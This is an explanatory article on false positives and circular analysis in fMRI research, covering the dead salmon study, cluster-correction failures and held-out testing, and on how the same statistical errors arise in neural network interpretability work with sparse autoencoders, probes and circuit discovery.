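# Circular analysis and false positives in neuroimaging, and the same errors in neural network interpretability

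## How brain imaging and interpretability get from many measurements to a few findings

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity across the brain while a person performs a task. Interpretability is the study of the inner workings of artificial neural networks, such as the language models behind chatbots. Researchers in both fields collect tens of thousands of measurements at a time but can describe only a handful, and some common ways of choosing them lead to false or exaggerated findings. Neuroscientists confronted this problem around 2009, when one team reported apparent brain activity in a dead salmon and others showed that many published analyses were circular because researchers had selected measurements and then tested them on the same data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability now needs a similar overhaul of its statistics.

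### From blood flow to a region of the brain

An fMRI scanner measures changes in the blood's oxygen content, which occur because active brain tissue uses more energy and draws more blood. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes this blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal as an indirect measure of neuronal activity that mixes changes in blood flow, blood volume and oxygenation. The scanner records a separate signal over time for each voxel, a small box of tissue. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, a 2009 paper on circularity by Vul, Harris and colleagues, gives typical figures of 40,000 to 500,000 voxels per image, 1 to 125 cubic millimetres per voxel, and a new image every two or three seconds. Researchers then usually smooth the images by averaging each voxel with its neighbours, and in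 group studies they map every participant's brain onto a standard one.

The activity during one task means little by itself, because almost any task engages most of the brain. Reading a word and pressing a button already takes the visual and the motor cortex. Researchers therefore work with a contrast, the difference in signal between two conditions. A participant might alternate in mixed order between reading words and looking at patterns that contain no language. For each voxel, a regression then fits

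y = β₀ + β₁x + ε

where y is the signal in a given image, x is 1 during reading and 0 during patterns, β₁ is the contrast, and ε is noise, meaning everything in the signal that the task does not explain. (Real models also allow for the sluggishness of blood flow.) The same test runs on one voxel after another, a practice that *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* calls "mass-univariate" and describes as the gold standard of the field.

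To reduce a map of voxels to a single number, researchers choose a set of voxels, called a region of interest (ROI), and average over it. They can define the region by anatomy, for example by taking every voxel in the amygdala. *Building bridges between brain and behavior* describes a refinement that weights each voxel in the average by its probability of belonging to the region, as given by an atlas. Researchers can also define the region by function, for example by taking the voxels that responded more to reading than to patterns. Vul and colleagues consider the critical question about any such summary to be "How was this set of voxels selected?"

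To decide whether a contrast counts as a finding, researchers test it against a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. In this example, the null hypothesis is that a voxel's signal does not differ between reading and looking at patterns. The p-value is the probability of getting a contrast at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) points out that when there is no effect, 5% of tests will still come out significant at this threshold. People often mistake the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

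### The parts of a network

Suppose a language model receives the text "The car is blue. The colour of the car is" and continues with "blue". A researcher wants to know what inside the model represents the colour.

As the model processes the text, its parts produce numbers called activations. The smallest part, a neuron, produces one number at each position in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes what a neuron for blue would look like. Its activation would be large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and changing it would shift the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also look for features, which are directions or learned components in the activations that stand for a concept and can spread over many neurons.

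One way to find features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate model that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. One feature might be active on "blue" and little else. The SAE's encoder turns a vector of activations into a long list of feature strengths, mostly zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction per active feature. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt vector. In its main experiments, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer of the small language model GPT-2 and kept the 64 strongest at each position.

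Most current language models are transformers, which have components called attention heads that move information between positions in the text. In the example, a head may carry the colour from the first sentence to the end of the second. A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to predict from the activations whether the car is blue. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

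To test for use, researchers intervene. Ablation removes a component's activation, for instance by setting it to zero. Patching replaces it with the activation from another input. Here the other input would be "The car is red. The colour of the car is", and the effect of a head is

effect = output(blue text, head's activation from the red text) − output(blue text, head's own activation)

with the output measured as, say, the model's preference for "blue" over "red". A large drop means that the head carries colour in this pair of texts. A circuit is the subset of components and connections that together carry out the behaviour, and its faithfulness is how well it reproduces the behaviour of the full network by itself.

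### Four steps in common

Voxels and neurons have little in common physically, but the route from measurement to finding is much the same.

| Step | Brain imaging | Interpretability | Error that enters here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure many parts | BOLD signal at every voxel | Activations of neurons, features or heads on a set of texts | Free analytic choices, here and at every later step |
| Score each part | Contrast between tasks, or correlation with a behaviour | Difference between blue and other texts, probe accuracy, or effect of patching | Too many tests; a weak null hypothesis |
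| Keep the best | Voxels above a threshold | Top neurons or features, or the edges of a circuit | Inflated estimates |
| Describe the survivors | Average signal or correlation in the region | A label such as "blue", an effect size, a faithfulness score | Reuse of the selecting data |

A researcher might use 200 sentences, half of them about blue things, to test which of an SAE's 32,000 features respond to blue. If no feature had anything to do with blue, about 1,600 would still pass a threshold of 0.05, because that threshold is meant for a single test. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses an SAE of the same size to illustrate this problem of many tests.

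The choice of null hypothesis matters just as much. The hypothesis "this feature is equally active on both sets of sentences" is easy to reject for reasons unrelated to colour. If the blue sentences mention the sky more often, a feature for weather will pass the test, and if they are longer, so will a feature for sentence length. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't prevent this error, because the difference in activity is real and the mistake is attributing it to colour.

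Ranking inflates the scores at the top of the list. Each score is the sum of a true effect and chance error, so the top-ranked parts tend to be those whose error happened to be high. Makin and Orban de Xivry simulated pairs of unrelated variables, whose true correlation was zero. The correlations that passed as significant ranged from roughly 0.5 to 0.75 in size with 15 observations, and from 0.2 to 0.25 with 100.

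When the researcher now describes the winning feature using the same 200 sentences, the luck that helped select it also affects its label and its effect size. This is circular analysis. Makin and Orban de Xivry point out that selection is harmless when the later result is statistically independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis. The usual way to achieve this is to test on held-out data, which played no part in the selection. In interpretability, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) compared 100 SAE features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 neurons, choosing both sets at random so that no ranking could bias the comparison. Another model wrote an explanation of each feature and neuron, and each explanation was scored by how well it predicted activations on held-out text. On average, the features were significantly more interpretable than the neurons.

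The last error, free choice, is not tied to any single step. The researcher chooses the smoothing, the wording of the prompts, the cutoff and the measure of effect, and each combination is another chance for something to cross the threshold. Searching freely is a legitimate way to find hypotheses, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its demands, but it is an error to present the results of such a search as the results of a test.

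### Variation in a network that can be measured exactly

The idea of chance results seems to fit brains better than neural networks. A brain signal shifts with the scanner, the heartbeat and the participant's attention. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) describes neural networks as "fully observable and deterministic". The same text through the same weights gives the same activations, apart from rounding differences. This raises the question of what a p-value could refer to in a network.

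Whether an interpretability result has sampling error depends on the claim. "On these 200 sentences, this feature was more active when the subject was blue" has none, because it describes only those sentences, and anyone with the model can check it. "This feature stands for blue" also covers sentences that nobody ran, so the 200 are a sample. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) makes the same distinction for patching. A component's effect on one pair of inputs is exact, but a circuit is supposed to hold for a whole population of inputs, so researchers can only estimate the average effect from a finite set.

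A connection's measured effect varies widely across inputs. When Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effects of the connections in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean, and with a popular fast approximation it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 25 independent prompts reduces the standard error to 10% of the mean. But circuit discovery then applies a cutoff to the averages to decide which connections to keep, and the decision can flip for connections near the cutoff. The researchers resampled their prompts with replacement 100 times and repeated the search each time. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between two resulting circuits (shared connections divided by all connections in either) was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections.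 New prompts of the same kind gave a higher overlap of 0.79, perhaps because drawing with replacement repeats some prompts and leaves fewer distinct ones.

Some circuits are more stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent the difference between living and lifeless things, ran the search with three random seeds and different subsets of prompts, and the overlap stayed between 0.8 and 1.0. Three runs on one concept are not many, but they show that stability should be measured case by case. Few studies measure it. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement.

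Another source of variation is the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights. Researchers can ignore it if their claims are only about the one released model they studied, but if they generalize to language models, they have in effect scanned a single participant. Nandan and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 Small from separate training runs and found that under 6% of neurons had a close counterpart in another copy, or about 11% by a looser criterion. Ablating those few neurons changed the output far more than ablating the others. Attention heads match better. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, retrained small transformers up to 50 times per design and scored each head by its similarity to the closest head in the same layer of the other copies. In an eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about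 0.70 in layer 5. Because the score uses the closest match, it if anything overstates how stable the heads are. The residual stream, the running total to which all the components add their output, was more stable than the heads.

The results of analysis tools can also depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report that in one case, SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features when they differed only in seed. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with a much smaller dictionary on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features came back nearly every time, while a smaller group almost never did. These unstable features were active less often and contributed little to the model's predictions. Although they differed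 individually between runs, as a group they spanned much the same region of activation space. So a claim about one particular feature for blue may fail to replicate even when a claim about the region around it holds up. Seeds matter less for probes. A regularised logistic regression has a single best solution whatever the seed, so it varies mainly with the choice of training sentences.

The remaining factor is the researcher's own choices, which can outweigh the others. Méloux and colleagues compared two versions of the same method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using a task where the model must continue a text with a later year than the one it contains. The versions differed in how they combined effects across prompts and what they substituted for a component's activation. One produced a circuit of 28 connections and the other a circuit of 10, with an overlap of 0.086, or three shared connections.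 Yet the two circuits were about equally faithful, each differing from the full model on roughly a fifth of the inputs.

More prompts would reduce some of this variation. They would not help if several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well even with unlimited data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this non-identifiability and regards it as the deeper problem. Two nearly disjoint circuits with the same faithfulness look like an example, though Méloux and colleagues write only that instability on this scale is consistent with non-identifiability, and that a finite sample and a rough approximation could also account for part of it.

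## Many tests at once and the dead salmon experiment

The easiest of these errors to calculate is the one that comes from running many tests. Suppose a researcher looks for an effect that does not exist and calls a result significant when p is below a. Each test gives a false positive with probability a and avoids one with probability 1 − a. In m independent tests, the probability of avoiding all of them is (1 − a)^m, so

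P(at least one false positive) = 1 − (1 − a)^m

and the expected number of false positives is m × a. Statisticians call the probability for the whole set the family-wise error rate (FWER). With a threshold of 0.05, it passes one half after only 14 tests.

A brain scan involves far more tests. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, gives 130,000 voxels as typical for a full image. At a threshold of 0.001, the expected number of false positives is 130, and the probability of getting none is 0.999^130,000, or about 3 in 10^57. The 60,000 or so voxels that contain brain would still yield about 60. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, early fMRI studies nonetheless commonly used 0.001 without correction. That threshold looks severe because it is 50 times stricter than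 the usual 0.05.

### Neighbouring voxels

The formula assumes independent tests, but the blood-oxygen signal is correlated between neighboring voxels, and smoothing strengthens the correlation. In an extreme case, the 130,000 voxels would form 1,000 blocks of 130, with every voxel in a block carrying exactly the same signal. There would then be only 1,000 separate tests, and the chance of at least one false positive at 0.001 would fall to 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. The expected number of false voxels would still be 130, because expected values add whether or not the tests are independent, but the false voxels would occur in whole blocks of 130.

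Correlation therefore means that fewer experiments produce false positives, but the false positives that do occur tend to form clusters that look like findings. Many researchers who did not correct for the number of tests relied instead on a minimum cluster size, typically between 6 and 20 voxels. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains the reasoning for this, which is that noise is less likely to push two neighbouring voxels over a threshold than one. That is true, but how much less likely depends on the image's smoothness and number of voxels. Bennett and colleagues point out that researchers used the same cluster-size cutoffs for 15,000 voxels as for 45,000.

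### A dead fish in the scanner

To show what this could lead to, Bennett and colleagues scanned a mature Atlantic salmon. It measured about a foot and a half, weighed just under four pounds and, in their words, "was not alive at the time of scanning". They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to determine which emotion the person in each one was feeling, a task they later gave to human volunteers. The photographs came in 12 blocks, each with four photographs of 2.5 seconds followed by 12 seconds of rest. The scanner recorded 140 images in 5.8 minutes. (On their 2009 conference poster, Bennett and colleagues instead give 15 photographs of ten seconds each and a scan of 5.5 minutes.)

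They processed the data much as they would have for a person, with 8 mm of smoothing and a regression in every voxel that compared photographs with rest. Their threshold was p < 0.001, uncorrected, with a minimum of three voxels per cluster. A cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column passed. The team then repeated the analysis with two standard corrections, one for the FWER and one for the false discovery rate, each set to 0.05. No voxel passed with either correction, even when they relaxed both rates to 0.25.

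The poster also reports that 16 of the 8,064 voxels searched were significant before correction, when chance alone would give about 8. This excess is not surprising, because correlation between voxels makes the count vary more from scan to scan, and the analysis did not account for the correlation of each voxel's noise over time, which tends to make p-values too small.

The salmon result adds little evidence beyond the arithmetic of multiple testing, and it is not evidence against studies that corrected for it. The demonstration was effective because nobody could defend the result, whereas the same cluster in a living person might have passed for a centre of social understanding. Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish* reported that the poster delighted bloggers, a few of whom claimed that the fish had been deep in thought. In interpretability, networks with random weights play the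 same role as the salmon, because they have learned nothing for an analysis to find.

The salmon experiment was a satire of a common practice, reporting results without correcting for multiple tests. Bennett and colleagues reviewed fMRI papers from 2008 and found that 193 of 260 in *NeuroImage*, or 74%, had corrected. The share ranged from 60% to 75% in four other journals, and at one conference poster session only 9 of 42 researchers had corrected. Some researchers chose which contrasts to correct based on how each came out. Correction had not obviously become more common a few years later. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a count of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, of which 41% reported no formal correction.

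### Three ways to correct

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. The chance of at least one false positive is at most the sum of the individual chances, so running m tests at a threshold of a/m each keeps that chance at or below a, however the tests are correlated. For 130,000 voxels and an FWER of 0.05, each voxel has to reach p < 0.00000038. This is stricter than necessary when voxels are correlated. In the example with 1,000 identical blocks, a threshold of 0.00005 would have been enough.

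Random field theory adapts the threshold to the smoothness of the image. The software first estimates the smoothness as a width in millimetres, roughly the distance over which noise in one place resembles noise in another. It then divides the volume into cubes with sides of that width, called resels (resolution elements). The next step is to work out how many separate peaks of pure noise would rise above a height t. For a Gaussian field in three dimensions with R resels and a high t, this is approximately

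expected peaks ≈ 0.117 × R × (t² − 1) × e^(−t²/2)

Finally, the software chooses the t at which the expected number of peaks is 0.05. Two peaks then hardly ever occur in the same image, so the expected number is nearly the same as the probability of at least one. With 60,000 voxels and 1,000 resels, t is about 4.64 standard deviations, compared with 4.79 under Bonferroni, and the corresponding p-value threshold is about twice as lenient.

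Both of these methods guard against even a single false positive. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has a looser aim, to limit the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with k × q/m, where q is the chosen rate. The last p-value at or below its limit counts as a discovery, and so do all the smaller ones. With ten tests and q = 0.05, the limit rises by 0.005 at each rank:

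| Rank | p-value | Uncorrected (limit 0.05) | Bonferroni (limit 0.005) | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | pass | pass | 0.005 | pass |
| 2 | 0.004 | pass | pass | 0.010 | pass |
| 3 | 0.012 | pass | – | 0.015 | pass |
| 4 | 0.018 | pass | – | 0.020 | pass |
| 5 | 0.03 | pass | – | 0.025 | – |
| 6 | 0.04 | pass | – | 0.030 | – |
| 7 | 0.2 | – | – | 0.035 | – |
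| 8 | 0.4 | – | – | 0.040 | – |
| 9 | 0.6 | – | – | 0.045 | – |
| 10 | 0.9 | – | – | 0.050 | – |

Six results are significant without correction, two with Bonferroni and four with Benjamini-Hochberg. If the third p-value had been 0.016, it would have exceeded its own Benjamini-Hochberg limit but still counted as significant, because the fourth p-value is within its limit.

Estimating the share of false positives at each possible cutoff shows why the limit rises. If all ten effects were absent, a cutoff of 0.018 would let through 10 × 0.018 = 0.18 false positives on average. Four results pass it, so the estimated share is 0.18/4, or 4.5%. At a cutoff of 0.04, six results pass and the estimated share is 0.4/6, or 6.7%, which is too high. The guarantee applies to the average over many studies and requires tests that are independent or positively correlated in certain ways. When there are no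 real effects, as in the salmon, every discovery is false, so the FDR equals the FWER.

Voxels are an awkward unit for a false discovery rate because one real effect spreads over many of them. *Topological FDR for neuroimaging* (Chumbley, Worsley and colleagues, 2010) therefore gives each peak in the map a p-value from random field theory and applies Benjamini-Hochberg to the peaks. In the paper's simulations, this was more sensitive than controlling the family-wise error rate, with a minimal increase in false positives.

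Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg require only a list of p-values, so a researcher can also apply them to the 32,000 features of an SAE. Random field theory doesn't apply, because the features have no spatial layout. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove circular selection, which Bennett and colleagues treat as a separate error.

### A correction that failed

Controlling the FWER voxel by voxel detects so little that most fMRI researchers test the size of clusters instead. The software keeps every voxel that passes a cluster-defining threshold, say p = 0.01, and joins adjacent ones into clusters. It then calculates the cluster size that noise alone would exceed in only 5% of analyses, and reports every cluster larger than that. This cutoff is based on a model of the noise, usually random field theory, unlike the three-voxel minimum in the salmon study.

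Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested that model in *Cluster failure* (2016). They needed real scans without any effect in them, so they took resting-state data, recorded while people lay in the scanner with no task, and analysed the data as if there had been a task. An earlier version of the study, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015), describes the pretend tasks. One alternated 30 seconds of activity with 30 seconds of rest, and another had events of one to four seconds at irregular intervals. For each analysis, the researchers drew 20 or 40 healthy people at random and either compared one half of the group with the other or looked for a response that the whole group shared. Any significant result was a false positive. They ran 1,000 such analyses for every combination of settings in the three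 most common software packages (SPM, FSL and AFNI) and counted how many contained at least one false positive. If a correction worked, 5% of the analyses would. The 2016 study included 3 million analyses in total.

Voxel-by-voxel correction passed the test and was often stricter than necessary. Cluster correction failed. The chance that an analysis of pure noise would turn up at least one false cluster was as high as 60% in the earlier version of the paper and 70% in the final one. This does not mean that 70% of published clusters are false. The rates were worst with a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01 and much better with 0.001, though usually still above 5%. Eklund and colleagues also tried a rule close to the one the salmon data had passed. It required only p < 0.001 in each voxel and a cluster of at least 80 cubic millimetres. With all but one of the tools, it produced a false positive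 in 50% to 90% of analyses.

Two of the model's assumptions about noise turned out to be wrong. The model assumes that the correlation between voxels falls off with distance along a Gaussian curve, but in real scans the correlation has a much longer tail. Noise in distant voxels is therefore more correlated than the model assumes, and it forms larger clusters than expected. The tail matters most at low cluster-defining thresholds, which produce large clusters. The model also assumes that the image is equally smooth everywhere, but smoothness varies across the brain, and false clusters were most common in the posterior cingulate and rarest in white matter.

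A permutation test avoids both assumptions. To compare two groups, the researcher shuffles the group labels, recomputes the whole map and records the size of the largest cluster. After thousands of shuffles, the size that only 5% of the maps exceed becomes the cutoff. The shuffled maps keep the real noise and its correlations, so the researcher doesn't have to model them. In comparisons between groups, this test produced false positives at the intended 5% rate. It sometimes failed when testing for a response shared by one group. That version of the test flips the sign of each person's data at random, which is valid only if the errors are symmetric. An SAE researcher can shuffle sentence labels in the same way.

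Press coverage exaggerated the problem. *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) collected headlines saying that a software bug had put 15 years of brain research in doubt. AFNI did have a bug, but fixing it only lowered the false positive rate from 31.0% to 27.1% in one example. The paper behind the headlines had made a worse exaggeration when it said its results questioned the validity of some 40,000 studies, roughly the entire fMRI literature.

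*Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols's post on the NISOx blog, calls 40,000 the one number he regretted and roughly estimates the true figure. About 80% of the 40,000 papers contained original data. Of these, 59% corrected for multiple tests, 79% of the corrected papers used clusters, and 24% of the cluster papers used a threshold of 0.01 or looser, which leaves about 3,500 papers. The same calculation implies that about 13,000 papers had not corrected at all, so by this count the failure to correct that the salmon experiment illustrated was more widespread than the problem Eklund and colleagues had found. The journal at first declined to print a correction, but later did.

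Other researchers disputed how bad the failure was. *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data*, by Brown and Behrmann, introduces a set of letters from 2017 on the dispute. In one, Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, called the conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" and noted that most false positive rates in the main comparison lay between 20% and 40% at the looser threshold and between 5% and 15% at the stricter one. Eklund and colleagues conceded that quoting the maximum had given too pessimistic a view. In another letter, Kessler and colleagues reanalysed real task data with a permutation-based FDR. Nearly all the clusters found with a threshold of 0.001 remained significant, but with 0.01 only those with a corrected p-value below 0.00001 reliably did. Eklund and colleagues replied that this cutoff may not apply to other scanners, sample sizes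 or software.

Flandin and Friston (2016), in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, read the results as support for random field theory. The theory's formula for cluster size is an approximation that was already known to hold only at high thresholds. When they compared two groups at a threshold of 0.001, they got acceptable error rates. They had also kept the voxels near their original 3 mm, whereas Eklund and colleagues had resampled them to 2 mm. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *Cluster failure*, confirm that the choice of voxel size matters a great deal. These points don't justify the use of 0.01 in earlier papers, but they do indicate that the main fault was in how people applied the theory.

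The other criticism was that resting-state scans are not true null data, because resting brains have organised activity of their own. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017), in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data*, answer that this activity is part of the noise in any task experiment, and that software should handle it. They had also split people who performed a real task into two random groups, and found the same false positive rates. This is strong evidence because two random halves of one group differ only by chance, whatever their brains are doing.

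Flandin and Friston had a narrower complaint about the analyses of single groups. Everyone had the same pretend task, so any fluctuation that occurred at the same moments in every scan would look like a shared response. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) gave each person a different random timing, and the false positive rates did not fall. But in scans from Oulu, Finland, the pretend tasks often correlated with signals near a large vein. Removing such artefacts and using a two-sided test brought the permutation method's false positive rate down to 5%, while the standard cluster test in FSL still produced too many false positives.

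The same paper shows why a stricter significance level is a poor fix. Lowering the corrected level from 5% to 1% should cut false positives to a fifth, but with the faulty model about 69% of them remained, because its errors are worst for the most extreme results. In older studies, Eklund and colleagues advise being most sceptical of uncorrected findings and of clusters formed at a threshold of 0.01 that only just reach significance. Large clusters with p-values far below 0.05 may well survive a reanalysis.

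### Missed effects

Every correction also hides some real effects. A voxel whose true effect gives an average test statistic of 3.5 standard deviations passes an uncorrected threshold of 0.001 about two times in three, but with a Bonferroni correction for 130,000 voxels it passes only about one time in fourteen. If a hundred such voxels were scattered over the brain, the corrected map would show about seven of them, and a reader could easily conclude that the effect was confined to a few spots.

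*The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* traces the habit of treating false positives as the worse error to the statistician R. A. Fisher. He wrote in 1925 that researchers using a threshold of 0.05 would rarely follow a false lead, and accepted that they would miss small effects when they had little data. But researchers at the time calculated by hand, on small datasets, and mostly tested hypotheses they already had. Guarding strictly against false positives makes a researcher miss far more real effects when running 100,000 tests.

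In 2009, Lieberman and Cunningham argued on these grounds for a more lenient rule, p < 0.005 with a minimum of ten voxels. Their concern was reasonable, but the rule did not guarantee any particular balance between the two errors. Bennett and colleagues cite simulations in which the rule produced clusters from pure noise almost every time. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* examined 225 papers and found that 152 used the citation to justify their threshold. Only 30 of those used the recommended threshold, and none matched both the voxel size and the smoothing assumed in the original simulation.

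Better ways to miss fewer real effects include controlling the FDR, which accepts some false positives but limits their expected share, and running fewer tests on larger units. Noble, Mejia and colleagues (2022) argue for the second approach in *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference*. *PRISME*, a toolbox for measuring how often different methods detect real effects, includes tests that produce one p-value per brain network and tests that produce a single p-value for the whole brain. These tests are less precise, because a significant result for a network does not show which of its parts responded.

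Nichols's preferred remedy, described on the NISOx blog, is for every study to publish its complete statistical map, including the voxels that did not pass the threshold. Other researchers could then combine the maps, and twenty studies together might establish an effect too weak for any one of them to establish alone.

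## Choosing voxels and testing them on the same data

Researchers who correct properly for the number of tests can still make an error in the next step. They usually group the voxels that passed the test into a region, average them, and examine the result more closely, for example in a bar chart of the region's response to each condition. If they use the same scans to choose the region and to measure its responses, the bar chart can be wrong even when the map of significant voxels is right. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) gave this error its standard definition and showed how badly it can distort results.

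### When selection does harm

A selective analysis selects part of the data and calculates a result from that part alone. It is circular if the selection biases the result. This cannot happen when the result statistic is independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis.

A researcher can apply this condition by imagining thousands of repeats of the whole experiment with no effect present. Noise alone would then determine which voxels pass and what results they give. The selection is harmless if knowing that a voxel passed would not help predict its result, but if the voxels that pass tend to have high results, the reported number partly measures the selection.

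Choosing the amygdala from an anatomical atlas meets the condition, because the atlas contains no information about the noise in these scans. Testing the chosen voxels on held-out scans also meets it, even with the same contrast, because only real effects carry over to the new scans. Choosing voxels that respond more to reading than to patterns, and then testing reading against patterns in the same scans, violates it fully, because the selection and the test are the same comparison on the same data.

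The noise in the two sets of scans must also be independent. Dividing an experiment into odd and even runs usually achieves this, but dividing a run into odd and even images does not, because images taken two or three seconds apart share some noise. Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the sets must come from different people. Kriegeskorte and colleagues say they need not. Thomas Nichols says they must for group studies, because someone with an unusually strong response will have it in every run. Yarkoni (2010) quotes and endorses his view in *fourteen questions about selection bias, circularity, nonindependence, etc*. The two positions fit different claims, since new runs are enough for a conclusion about these twenty participants, but a conclusion about people in general needs new participants.

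Circular analysis distorts results, while selective reporting leaves out accurate ones. Kriegeskorte and colleagues compare circular analysis to retouching photographs and selective reporting to printing only some of them, though they add that circular analysis is usually accidental.

### Decoding a task from random numbers

Their first demonstration used real scans of volunteers looking at pictures of objects from several categories. In one task the volunteers judged whether each object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The aim was to find out whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, reflects the object's category, the task, or both. The analysis used decoding, which means predicting the condition from the pattern of activity across voxels.

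Kriegeskorte and colleagues first used all the runs to select every voxel in the region for which any two conditions differed at p < 0.001. Only then did they split the data into odd runs for training and even runs for testing. They averaged the patterns for each condition within each half. For each pair of conditions, they gave each test pattern the label of the training pattern it correlated with more strongly. With two labels to choose from, guessing would be right 50% of the time.

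They then put numbers from a random generator through the same steps, and repeated both analyses with voxels chosen independently of the test data.

| Voxels chosen with | Decoded | Real scans | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | Category | Above 90% | Equivalent to real scans |
| All runs | Task | Above 90% | Equivalent to real scans |
| Independent data | Category | About 75% | Chance |
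| Independent data | Task | Chance | Chance |

So the region carries information about categories, though less than the circular analysis suggested. The evidence that it carries information about the task disappeared.

Dividing the runs into training and test sets gave no protection because the voxels had already been selected using all the runs. When a voxel of pure noise shows a large difference between two conditions over all the runs, the difference usually has the same direction in the odd runs as in the even ones. If the two halves are equally noisy, the directions match at least 99.9% of the time for a voxel that passes at p < 0.001 for some pair of conditions, compared with 50% without selection. The selected voxels therefore agree between training and test, and the classifier picks up that agreement, so the pattern appears to have replicated.

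The same mistake can have large effects in much bigger datasets. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) predicted traits from the strength of connections between brain regions. They kept the 5% most useful connections, trained a model on four fifths of the participants and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every participant had been tested. They chose the connections using only the training participants in the correct version, and using all participants in the circular version. In a dataset of 424 to 605 young people, the circular version raised the correlation between predicted and actual attention problems from 0.01 to 0.48. The correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.47 for scores on a reasoning test, and only from 0.80 to 0.83 for age.

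The mistake therefore did the most damage where there was no real effect to detect. Among the study's four datasets, it did the least damage in the largest, which had almost 8,000 participants. The circular models also weighted connections differently from the correct models. The typical correlation between the two sets of coefficients was between 0.39 and 0.72, depending on the dataset and trait, so a researcher who used the circular models to learn which connections matter would also have been misled.

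The inflation can be more modest in smaller clinical samples. *Inflated prediction accuracy of neuropsychiatric biomarkers caused by data leakage* (Shim, Lee and Hwang, 2021) describes an attempt to distinguish 58 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder from 58 healthy people using 5,940 measures of electrical brain activity. Average accuracy was 77% or 80%, depending on the classifier, when the researchers chose the measures using all 116 people, but 68% with both classifiers when they chose them using only the training data.

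### A false difference in a real region

The voxels in the decoding example were also chosen with an uncorrected threshold, an error closely related to testing them on the same data. If a researcher tests every voxel at p < 0.01, picks one that passes and repeats the test on the same scans, the new p-value is guaranteed to be below 0.01. Neither p-value is valid, because neither accounts for all the other voxels tested.

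But correcting the original test does not make the later analysis safe. Correction limits how often researchers find an active region where none exists, so a corrected map supports the claim that there is activation somewhere. The exact outline of the region is a new hypothesis, drawn from the map and not yet tested. Even around a truly active region, noise pushes some voxels at the edge over the threshold and keeps others below it, so the outline partly reflects noise even after correction.

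Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed this with a simulated scan of 18,000 voxels, 200 images and four conditions, A to D. A block of 100 voxels in the middle was equally active in A and B and inactive in C and D. They added noise, smoothed the result and mapped the contrast A − D, using a voxel threshold of p < 0.0001 and a minimum cluster size that kept the family-wise error rate at 5%. They calibrated the minimum cluster size on 1,000 simulations of pure noise, so it did not depend on the kind of assumption that *Cluster failure* later found to be wrong.

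The active block showed up on the map. They then averaged the voxels in the region outlined on the map and compared A with B, whose true difference was zero. In 100 simulations, the comparison was significant 20 times at p < 0.05 and 9 times at p < 0.01, when a valid test would give about 5 and 1. When they outlined the region with separate data, the distortion disappeared.

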